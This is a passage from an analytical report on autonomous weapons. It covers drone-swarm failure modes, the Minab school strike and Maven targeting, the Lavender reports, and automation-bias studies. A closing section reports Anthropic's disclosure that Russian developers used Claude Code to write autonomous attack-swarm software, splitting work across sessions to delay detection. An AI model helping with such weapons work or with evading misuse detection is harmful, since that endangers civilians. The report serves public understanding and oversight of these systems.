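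Groups of drones can also behave in ways that no test of a single drone would reveal. Suppose engineers give every drone two rules, to stay inside a permitted box and to move away from any drone closer than 20 metres. They give the second rule priority to prevent collisions. A drone flying alone will never leave the box. But when 50 drones crowd around a target near the edge, the ones on the outside will keep moving away from their neighbours until some have left the box. Each drone has followed its rules, but those outside the box may now attack whatever is there.

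The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of drones. A group of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 45 for ten drones and 499,500 for 1,000. The California boat collision involved only two boats, yet only a test at sea exposed the problem.

### How one false detection spreads

Autonomous drones already make mistakes when operating alone. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The error wasted one drone, but in a swarm the same drone might first have sent the others data misidentifying the debris as a vehicle.

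This example uses assumed numbers to show how such a report can become more convincing as drones pass it on. Before any drone observes it, an object in a field has a 20% chance of being an enemy truck, or odds of 1 to 4. A positive detection multiplies the odds by four, and drones attack when the estimated probability is at least 90%.

1. Drone A looks at a tractor and detects a truck. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%, so it holds back and reports the truck to drone B.
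2. Drone B cannot see the object, but it adds the report to its own map and sends the map to the others as if it were a new detection.
3. Drone A receives the map and takes it as confirmation. The odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.
4. Drone C has also received A's report and passes it on. Drone A counts this as another detection, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

Drone A now attacks, although only one drone has looked at the tractor, and only once. Every other drone that counts the three messages separately will reach the same 94%. If the swarm's rules assign three drones to each truck, two more will join the attack and may leave a real target to do so.

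Engineers who combine data from many sensors sometimes call this problem "data incest". They usually prevent it by labeling each detection with the time and the drone that made it, so that it isn't counted twice. Labeling works against repeated messages but doesn't prevent errors that the drones share. If three drones each look at the tractor and run a model that confuses tractors with trucks, the labels will correctly show three separate detections, even though all three are wrong.

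An enemy could exploit the way drones share detections. A decoy that fools one drone may draw in a large part of the swarm, and a forged message could do the same without a decoy. The swarm can check that messages come from its own members, but that check will not catch a wrong detection sent by a genuine drone.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and each has a 0.001 chance of attacking something it shouldn't. Both numbers are assumed. If the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The chance of at least one is

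1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

The chance that all 1,000 go wrong together is so small that it can be ignored.

Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's error chance comes from a common cause, such as a bad software update or a uniform missing from the model's training data. In one launch out of 10,000, this cause makes every drone attack the wrong target. The other nine-tenths of the error chance remains independent for each drone. Each drone is as reliable as before, to within rounding, but the whole swarm is much more likely to err at once.

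| For a launch of 1,000 drones | All errors independent | A tenth from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 59% |
| Standard deviation of the number | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that all 1,000 go wrong together | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

The chance of at least one error falls slightly because some of the errors now occur together in a single rare launch. A commander who looked only at the first two rows might think the second swarm is a little safer.

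If each launch had a one in 10,000 chance of total failure, an army that launched 100 such swarms a year for ten years would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one total failure. Testing would be very unlikely to reveal the danger in advance. Engineers can measure a single drone's error rate in a few thousand flights, but they can't tell from those flights how much of the error is shared across the swarm. To have a 95% chance of seeing the shared failure once, they would need to launch the whole swarm about 30,000 times.

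Nuclear engineers have often used the same assumption of a tenth as a first estimate of the fraction of backup pump failures that are shared, when they lack better data. The fraction could be considerably higher for drones, because copies of a program are identical, while pumps differ slightly in wear and maintenance.

Real weapons have had faults of this kind. In 2007, according to Scientific American, the British military hastily redesigned its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan because of fears that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truck carrying insurgents. Every missile of that type would have shared the flaw because it was in the design. The military caught the problem in time because people could foresee that mistake, but a trained model may confuse things that nobody would think to compare.

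An army could limit the damage by dividing 1,000 drones into ten groups and giving each group independently developed software. If each program had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing completely, one would fail about once in 1,000 launches instead of once in 10,000, but the failure would involve 100 drones instead of 1,000. The average number of wrong attacks would stay the same. The army would also have to pay for ten programs, which might still share faults if their developers had used the same training images.

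### Why one person cannot supervise a large swarm

Human approval could in principle stop a false detection before it led to an attack, but a large swarm could require more decisions than one person can make in time. Suppose each of 1,000 drones finds one object during a ten-minute search, and a person needs 15 seconds to examine each picture. One person would need more than four hours to check them all. To finish within ten minutes, the army would need 25 people working without a pause.

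Experiments suggest that even this is optimistic. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 2007) describes an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to decide where to send them. Each handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation. The researchers concluded that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, each person in the example could check 28 pictures in ten minutes, and the army would need 36 people.

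A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) measured the workload of people who commanded more than 100 drones and ground robots in a mock town at a US Army base. The commanders' estimated workload was often high but exceeded the overload threshold only about 3% of the time.

The two results are compatible because the jobs were different. The commanders in Adams's study gave groups of robots broad tasks, such as surveying a building, and let the software work out the details. They did not have to judge whether each detected object was a lawful target. One person can therefore direct a large swarm without being able to check each of its attacks.

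A person supervising a swarm acts less often than one who approves each attack, but has to make almost as many judgments, because they still have to notice which of many attacks is wrong. Patriot crews found this difficult with a single track on the screen. Showing the supervisor only the doubtful cases makes the workload manageable, but hides confident mistakes, such as the tractor misidentified with 94% confidence. Where jamming cuts the radio link, as Ukrainian drone crews must expect, the supervisor can no longer monitor the drones or stop an attack.

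### Swarms in trials and combat

Published trials have involved far fewer drones than the 1,000 in the calculation, and most accounts of them come from manufacturers or armed forces. In January 2025 Sweden's armed forces and the manufacturer Saab announced software meant to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once, and a plan to test it during an Arctic exercise that March. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a military university's trial and claimed that one soldier had supervised more than 200 drones in it.

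Combat use is more modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones, though the company had tested up to 25 together. One drone scouted ahead and the other two carried bombs. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones then coordinated with one another to determine when to strike. These drones count as a swarm because they adjusted to one another, which the ten drones near Bakhmut may not have done.

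Ukraine's large trial of AI guidance in September 2026 tested each drone's ability to hit a moving vehicle, so it provides no evidence about coordination between drones. The Chinese and Swedish announcements reveal little about safety because they give the number of drones but not how many false detections the drones made or passed on. A useful trial would give one drone a false target and count how many others followed it.

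### Kallenborn's argument that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn thinks that large swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He made the case in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, and in a 2021 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He limits it to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous. The argument has four premises:

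1. A weapon of mass destruction causes mass harm, and its users cannot reliably keep it from harming civilians.
2. The harm a swarm can do grows with the number of drones, and nothing sets a fixed upper limit on that number.
3. Full autonomy makes very large swarms practical, because people could not control so many drones individually.
4. Software will sometimes mistake civilians for soldiers, and in a fully autonomous swarm nobody is there to correct it.

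He concludes that such a swarm could kill tens of thousands of people, as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs did, but fewer than a large hydrogen bomb could.

The fourth premise has the most support. Kallenborn told Scientific American that weapons that home in on radar signals are fairly safe for civilians, because a child in the street does not carry a powerful radar. He considers weapons that rely on a camera "much, much more prone to error". The research on operator load supports the third premise.

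The second premise is more doubtful, because a small drone carries little explosive. By Kokhanovskyy's account, ten drones killed about two soldiers. At that rate, killing 20,000 people would take 100,000 drones. A crowded city might offer easier targets than a front line, but its people could go indoors. Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek argued in 2018 that swarms could deliver chemical or biological agents, which would greatly raise the number of deaths. But such an agent would already be a weapon of mass destruction without the swarm.

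An attacker needs even more drones to overcome defences. Guns, nets and interceptor drones stop some of them, and jamming can break the links between drones. But the drones may then keep attacking separately, as the ten near Bakhmut reportedly did, and waste more strikes on the same targets. Defenders can also run out of ammunition, and few cities have defences that could cope with thousands of drones at once.

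The cost depends mostly on the type of drone. A loitering munition that carries a few kilograms of explosive up to 50 km costs about $50,000, according to Scientific American. A simple piloted quadcopter costs roughly $500, though an autonomous one would cost more. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 20,000 deaths, with 0.2 deaths for each drone that gets through.

| Share of drones that defences stop | Drones needed | Cost at $500 each | Cost at $50,000 each |
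|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Half | 200,000 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | $500 million | $50 billion |

Many states could afford the cheaper versions, and Ukraine already produces millions of drones a year. It would be harder to get 100,000 short-range drones close to a city, launch them within a short time and keep them from colliding. The Chinese trial used more than 200 drones, about 1/500 of that number. A state that could do all this could probably also kill as many people with artillery or ordinary bombs, which are not usually classed as weapons of mass destruction.

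Whether a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction also depends on the definition. In 1948 a UN commission defined the term to cover atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. No existing swarm comes close to that effect. American criminal law defines the term broadly enough to include a grenade, so a single armed drone would also qualify.

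Kallenborn's argument is therefore sound as a warning about swarms of 100,000 drones, which may never be built, but his point about lack of control also applies to much smaller swarms. The users of ten drones near Bakhmut had no way to protect a civilian, a medic or a surrendering soldier once the search had begun. A swarm of 50, though far too small to compare with a nuclear weapon, could turn one false detection into dozens of deaths.

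## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which American commanders had approved as a military target based on a record about ten years out of date. The commanders' staff had prepared the target list with Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir.

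### The death toll

Nobody has published a final, independent count. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. News outlets differ on what Iranian state media's figure of 168 covers. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total number of dead, while Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 teachers.

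A fair estimate is that about 120 children died in the strike. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who objected that every figure came from the Iranian government. Her objection was reasonable at the time, but the more careful counts since then differ by only a few children. Zand also asked what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors.

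President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Within a week, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. According to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, a preliminary inquiry then attributed the strike to a targeting mistake by US Central Command, which had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

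### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one perimeter. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and by 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Online maps labelled it as a school, and it had a website.

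An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts looked at the building again in later years and still did not correct that database.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises CNN's report, says that much of the data behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets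 first and left most fixed sites unverified.

That order of work is sensible if the main worry is missing the target, because a missile launcher moves and a building doesn't. But people can turn a barracks into a school without changing its coordinates. If a fraction *r* of military sites changes use each year, the share that will have changed after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If 1% of sites change use each year, 9.6% will have changed after ten years. A list of 1,000 fixed targets with ten-year-old records would then contain about 96 buildings no longer used for their recorded purpose. Many would be empty or still military, but an air force that attacked all 1,000 would very likely hit some civilian buildings, however accurate its missiles were.

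### From a record to a proposed target

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and lets its users plan and coordinate operations, from choosing targets to command and control. The Pentagon has not published how the software handled the Minab record. In outline, a decision-support system of this kind works as follows:

1. The software loads records of known sites. Each record has coordinates, a description such as "naval headquarters" and a date.
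2. It adds newer material, such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Recognition models label the vehicles and buildings in the pictures.
3. It matches the new material to the old records, largely by location.
4. It ranks the sites by the commander's priorities.
5. It suggests a weapon and an aim point, and assembles a file.
6. Analysts, lawyers and commanders read the file and approve or reject the target.

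Step 1 can bring in outdated records, and the matching in step 3 can make them look current. A new satellite picture of Minab would have shown a two-storey building where the record placed one. Software that checks only whether the building is still standing would count this as confirmation, despite the football pitch in the same picture. The ranking can then make the mistake worse. The Guard Corps' navy was high on Central Command's list, so wrongly linking the school to that force would have raised the school's priority.

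Having many inputs offers little protection if several were copied from the same database. A reviewer may mistake three matching entries for three independent sources, just as a drone in a swarm may count one detection several times.

To catch the error, a person has to check how the building is used now, with evidence that doesn't come from the record. Several such checks would probably have worked at Minab:

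| Check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Age of the record | Data about ten years old, apparently with a warning that it needed review |
| New satellite images beside old ones | A dividing wall, separate entrances, painted walls and a football pitch |
| Notes in other intelligence systems | The analyst's entry from 2019 |
| Public maps and websites | The name of the school and pages about its pupils and teachers |
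| Who comes and goes, and when | Children arriving on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran |

The person would also need enough time for these checks and the authority to take the target off the list. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams for this work, which mapped where civilians were and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was customary but not required, and it is uncertain whether it would have caught the mistake, though comparing old and new pictures of the site probably would have.

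### What part AI played

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the school into Maven under its old military classification, and that Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this.

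People had written the wrong classification years earlier, and people also approved the strike. This evidence does not show that a model mistook the school for a base. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but no official has publicly contradicted it. Maven reportedly also incorporates Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The published findings do not connect Claude to the Minab target.

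The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show the embassy's new location, although it had moved about three years earlier.

AI may still have contributed to the Minab strike through automation bias and speed. If reviewers assumed that Maven had looked for contradictions, they had less reason to do so themselves, and neither the software nor the reviewers did. Maven also let a small staff prepare far more targets than they could check.

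Both explanations come from anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame software rather than their own commanders. They are also hard to reconcile with CNN's report. Bloomberg's sources describe people waiting for a warning that never came, while CNN's describe commanders who had a warning and set it aside. Both accounts could be true if the warning was in the old database but not in the file that Maven's users read. In that case the fault was a poorly engineered link between the two systems, as may have happened with the drone boats off California. If the warning was on the screen, the cause was careless deployment or something worse, and AI played a much smaller role.

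After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that anyone had ordered one before the war.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

American forces say they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Had they checked these targets one after another during that day, each would have had 86 seconds. But planners can check a target weeks ahead, and many people can work at once, so the time for each one depends on the staff as well as the calendar:

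minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each reviewer has ÷ targets

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, but it did not speed up comparing old and new photographs or telephoning the analyst who knew the site. When preparation gets faster and checking doesn't, either the files pile up or reviewers spend less time on each. For example, a headquarters with 20 reviewers working ten hours each could give two hours to each of 100 targets, but only 12 minutes to each of 1,000.

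Officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Even so, a proper check was feasible. At an assumed 30 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could finish in a single eight-hour shift. Central Command's former team of ten would have needed just over six working days, and the one person left on the team about three months.

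Commanders could also have checked only the records that carried warnings, or moved those targets to the second week. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, which is a strong reason to strike missile batteries and headquarters in daily use early, but a weaker one for a fixed building that no one had verified for ten years, since commanders did not know whether attacking it would weaken Iran at all.

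### The investigation and the UN's finding

Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command. By September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, mid-October 2026) reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, and the Senate's draft also includes a provision meant to force its release. Under the current House text, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by not declaring the investigation complete.

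A UN fact-finding mission found in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. In its view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. These findings are not legally binding. The US State Department said it gave the report no credibility, and the White House accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense".

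The mission also explains the choice of target differently. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The two explanations could both be true, because a report of a commander would seem more believable about a building already on file as a Guard Corps facility. But if that report put the school on the first day's list, Maven's ranking mattered less than Bloomberg's sources imply.

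No published evidence suggests that anyone meant to kill children, so the strike was an accident. Whether it was also misuse depends on what the commanders knew. If a commander never saw the warning, either the commander made a careless mistake or others failed to pass the warning on. If a commander read that the record was unreliable, had time to check it and approved the strike anyway, that decision comes close to the UN's description of recklessness.

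### The Lavender reports

Israeli officers say that software used in Gaza produced faulty records about people, whereas the faulty record at Minab described a building. Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham about a system called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham reported their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, in an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war, and that the army adopted its output widely after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 90% of them correct. They said officers then typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a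 man.

An error rate of 10% means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants by the army's own criteria. If the sample contained 300 names, the figure could plausibly be between 2,400 and 5,000. These figures count people wrongly marked, not people killed. The number of deaths could be lower, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, or higher, because the officers said many attacks took place at family homes, where others could also be killed.

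A system can produce this many errors while classifying nearly everyone correctly. Suppose it scored 500,000 men and correctly marked 33,300 as militants. The 3,700 men it marked by mistake would be fewer than 1% of those who were not militants. The errors make up a tenth of the list because civilians far outnumber militants, as friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles in 2003.

At twenty seconds per name, checking 37,000 names takes 206 hours, so ten officers could clear the whole list in under three working days. At half an hour per name, they would need more than seven months without a day off. The short check would also have removed few of the mistakes, because confirming that someone is a man catches only the women who were wrongly marked. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 men who were not militants, reducing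 the error rate only from 10% to 9.1%.

The Israeli military denied the main claims. In a statement that *The Guardian* published, it said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Testimony from six officers is better evidence than testimony from one, but they spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The military's statement about analysts describes a rule that an officer with dozens of names to review in a day may not follow. Records of how long each file was open before approval would do much to settle the 20-second claim, and the military could release those times without revealing its sources.

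### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people stop looking for themselves when a computer advises them. All 80 students in their simulated flying task had accurate instruments, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. The first result closely resembles what officials described at Central Command, where people treated the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

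*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to targeting. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to classify one of the pictures from memory, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. It was reasonable for them to consider a second opinion, because the pictures went by too fast for them to be sure, and a reviewer with 20 seconds and little information about a target is in much the same position.

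Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could increase automation bias, which fits Hawley's complaint that the Army trained its Patriot crews too briefly.

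Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained officers might do better, but they also work under deadlines and answer to commanders who want the target list finished. An experiment that gave professional targeting staff either 20 seconds or 20 minutes per file would be much more informative about Minab and Gaza.

### Whether software could protect civilians

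Software could also check proposed targets against the locations of schools and hospitals. A program can take seconds to measure the distance from each of 1,000 proposed targets to every school on a public map, and can still do so when its operators are tired. The Minab school was on public maps, so a simple program would probably have flagged it. This is a better argument for more software than any general claim about precision, because it addresses the mistake that killed these children.

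Such a program also has gaps. Maps of war zones are often incomplete, and families may shelter in a warehouse that no map marks as a shelter. If the software flags every target within 500 metres of a school, it may flag most targets in a city, and reviewers will learn to ignore the flags. At Minab, commanders had reportedly already disregarded one kind of warning. A flag would have protected the school only if it had blocked the strike until a named person had looked at new images and signed for the decision.

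Automation bias can also cancel some of the benefit. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 protected sites, and reviewers remove every site the software flags. Suppose also that they overlook the sites the software misses at the same rates as the students in Skitka's experiment, who overlooked 3% of events without an automated aid and 41% with one.

| How staff check the list | Protected sites left on it |
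|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, no software | 0.6 |
| Software that flags 80% of protected sites | 1.6 |
| Software that flags 90% | 0.8 |
| Software that flags 95% | 0.4 |

On these figures, the software has to find about 93% of protected sites to do better than careful people working alone. But if reviewers without software are so rushed that they overlook half the protected sites, ten will remain on the list. Software that flags 80% would leave only four, even if nobody looked at the rest. The case for flagging software is therefore strongest where the human check is already poor, and armies can improve that check by giving people more time.

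Before a war, an army could test whether targeting software changes how often reviewers miss protected sites. It could hide known schools and clinics in practice target lists, randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the software, give both groups the same deadline, and count the hidden sites each group left on the list. To reliably tell a 3% miss rate from a 6% one, it would need roughly 750 hidden sites per group. It would also need to count how often reviewers wrongly flagged valid targets and how often commanders overrode a correct flag.

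After a war starts, the most useful figures would be the total number of strikes and the share that hit protected sites. Both are necessary because faster software can lower that share while increasing the number of strikes. If it halves the share but lets an air force attack four times as many targets, the air force will hit twice as many schools and hospitals. The Pentagon's report on Minab may show whether anyone saw the warning about the school, but calculating these figures would also require records of the other strikes.

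## Misuse by states, armed groups and individuals

In 2026, developers in Russia used Claude, the language model that Maven reportedly incorporates, to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made the project public on 10 September. Governments and UN panels have usually learned of such work from wreckage and public records, but an AI company can sometimes detect it while the developers are still writing the code.

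### Anthropic's disclosure

The developers began their project, which they called DronDoc or Serafim, in mid-May 2026. They wanted a group of small drones that would find targets and crash into them. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for the drones to share information, carry on after losses, and choose whether to attack, observe or fly home. The design let the drones select a target and detonate without a person's approval, and its target categories included "person".

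The developers trained the recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and set it to treat Russian equipment as friendly. Anthropic doesn't mention a category for civilians. Footage from the front shows mostly soldiers and military vehicles, so a model trained on it would have little basis for distinguishing civilians from targets.

The tests took place in simulation and on real circuit boards. LB.ua's *Росіяни використали Claude для створення системи автономного рою ударних дронів* (2026) says it is unclear whether the swarm worked or whether anyone used it in combat.

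Anthropic found the project through its own investigations of suspected weapons work and banned the accounts. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of them used only for ordinary freelance work. The developers had disguised their location, and the company says people in its weapons cases also split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Splitting the work may do more to delay detection than to prevent it. If each session had an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, 100 sessions would have an 87% chance of raising at least one, but the first would come at the 50th session on average. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* points out that the safeguards did not stop the project immediately.

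It is hard to tell how much Claude contributed. According to Anthropic, the people in these cases already had the hardware and expertise, and used Claude to build and refine the software. The company charts how far the swarm software got through the usual stages of development, but judging Claude's contribution would also require knowing how far the same team would have got alone or with another model. The team was small and was working on coordination, vision and guidance at once, so Claude probably helped mostly by speeding up the work.

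No published evidence connects the project to the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July, and Anthropic's account of the case does not mention that strike. The dates make a connection unlikely. Ukraine says Russia had been testing AI versions of the Molniya around the city since May, when the developers had only just started. It is also uncertain whether the developers worked for the Russian state. They claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not confirm this and thinks they were freelancers.

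The project broke Anthropic's rules, which forbid weapons development. Writing software for an army's drones is not unlawful in itself, and Ukrainian companies do similar work, so whether the project was also misuse in the sense of preparing an unlawful attack depends on how its makers meant to use it. Their planned mission area included front-line Ukrainian cities, where such a weapon would be very hard to release lawfully.

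The report describes five other weapons cases. In one, a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. A test launch of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned its accounts too, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. In another, a Chinese military researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a second model on his own network, where no American company could switch it off. A ban can therefore slow such people down, but they keep what they have already made.

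Six cases also cannot show how common this kind of misuse is. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic gives no overall figures, so outsiders cannot estimate what share of misuse it catches.

### States

Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* argues that the gravest danger is governments deliberately using these weapons against civilians. This is reasonable, since states have by far the most drones, but in the best-documented campaign of this kind, human pilots chose the victims. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by attacking civilians in Kherson province with short-range drones, killing almost 150 people. The pilots could see through their cameras that they were chasing people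 on foot, on bicycles and in cars.

Human control therefore does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them. It does leave better evidence, because a pilot's video shows what he saw before he struck. If an autonomous drone had made the same attacks, prosecutors would have had to infer intent from its target categories and where its users sent it.

Autonomous weapons may appeal to repressive governments mainly because they reduce reliance on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, as much of the Romanian army eventually did in December 1989. A ruler using these weapons would still need technicians and launch crews, but fewer of them than soldiers, and none would have to look at the people they were killing. No government is publicly known to have used an autonomous weapon on protesters, perhaps partly because rifles and prisons already work and rulers usually want to frighten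 or arrest far more people than they want to kill.

Finding the right people is a separate task, and AI is already used for it. Anthropic reports that one user designed parts of a surveillance platform for the Iranian state with Claude. The platform combined number-plate recognition with identifiers intercepted from mobile phones. The same user also analysed the connections among 244 members of a private Telegram group. Neither tool was part of a weapon, but a list of names and places could be used to direct a drone as easily as a police car. Anthropic also tests how well its models can locate a person from fragments of information, and reports consistent progress in simulated tasks.

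The killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 shows how much of the work of an assassination is done before the shot. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Israeli agents had smuggled a machine gun into Iran in pieces and mounted it on a parked pickup truck. A remote operator aimed and fired it by satellite link, while software corrected for the signal delay and the car's movement. Fakhrizadeh's wife, sitting beside him, was not hit. The software made the shot possible, but the plan depended on agents who knew which road he would take and when. AI that can track thousands of people at once could make that knowledge much easier to get.

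### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups have used drones for at least a decade, nearly always with a pilot or a preset destination.

| Attack | Attacker | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, December 2016: reportedly 70 armed drones at nearly the same time | Islamic State | Pilots |
| Syria, January 2018: 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base | An armed group | Preset coordinates, according to Russia |
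| Red Sea, January 2018: three boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker | An armed group | Remote control |
| Saudi Arabia, September 2019: 25 drones and missiles against two oil plants | Disputed; reportedly Iran or a group with its help | Preset coordinates |
| Syria, August 2022: drones against an American base at Al-Tanf | A militia backed by Iran | Preset coordinates |

A drone that flies to preset coordinates has no pilot, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the exact place it will hit. Some news reports blur this distinction by calling any drone without a pilot "autonomous".

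Scharre cited both January 2018 attacks at the time and correctly predicted more like them. In August 2025, for example, Colombian authorities said that guerrillas had used a drone in an attack on a police helicopter, killing at least 12 officers. Public reports give no indication that software chose the target.

### Home-made, off-the-shelf and specialised weapons

How soon this changes depends on what each kind of weapon requires of its user. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 study by Paul O'Neill and two colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think-tank, divides autonomous weapons into three types: "minimum viable product", "military off the shelf" and "boutique".

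| Type | What the user needs | Likelihood of spread | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made, from civilian parts and free software | Some programming skill and a setting with few kinds of target | Very high | Small for one weapon, larger in great numbers |
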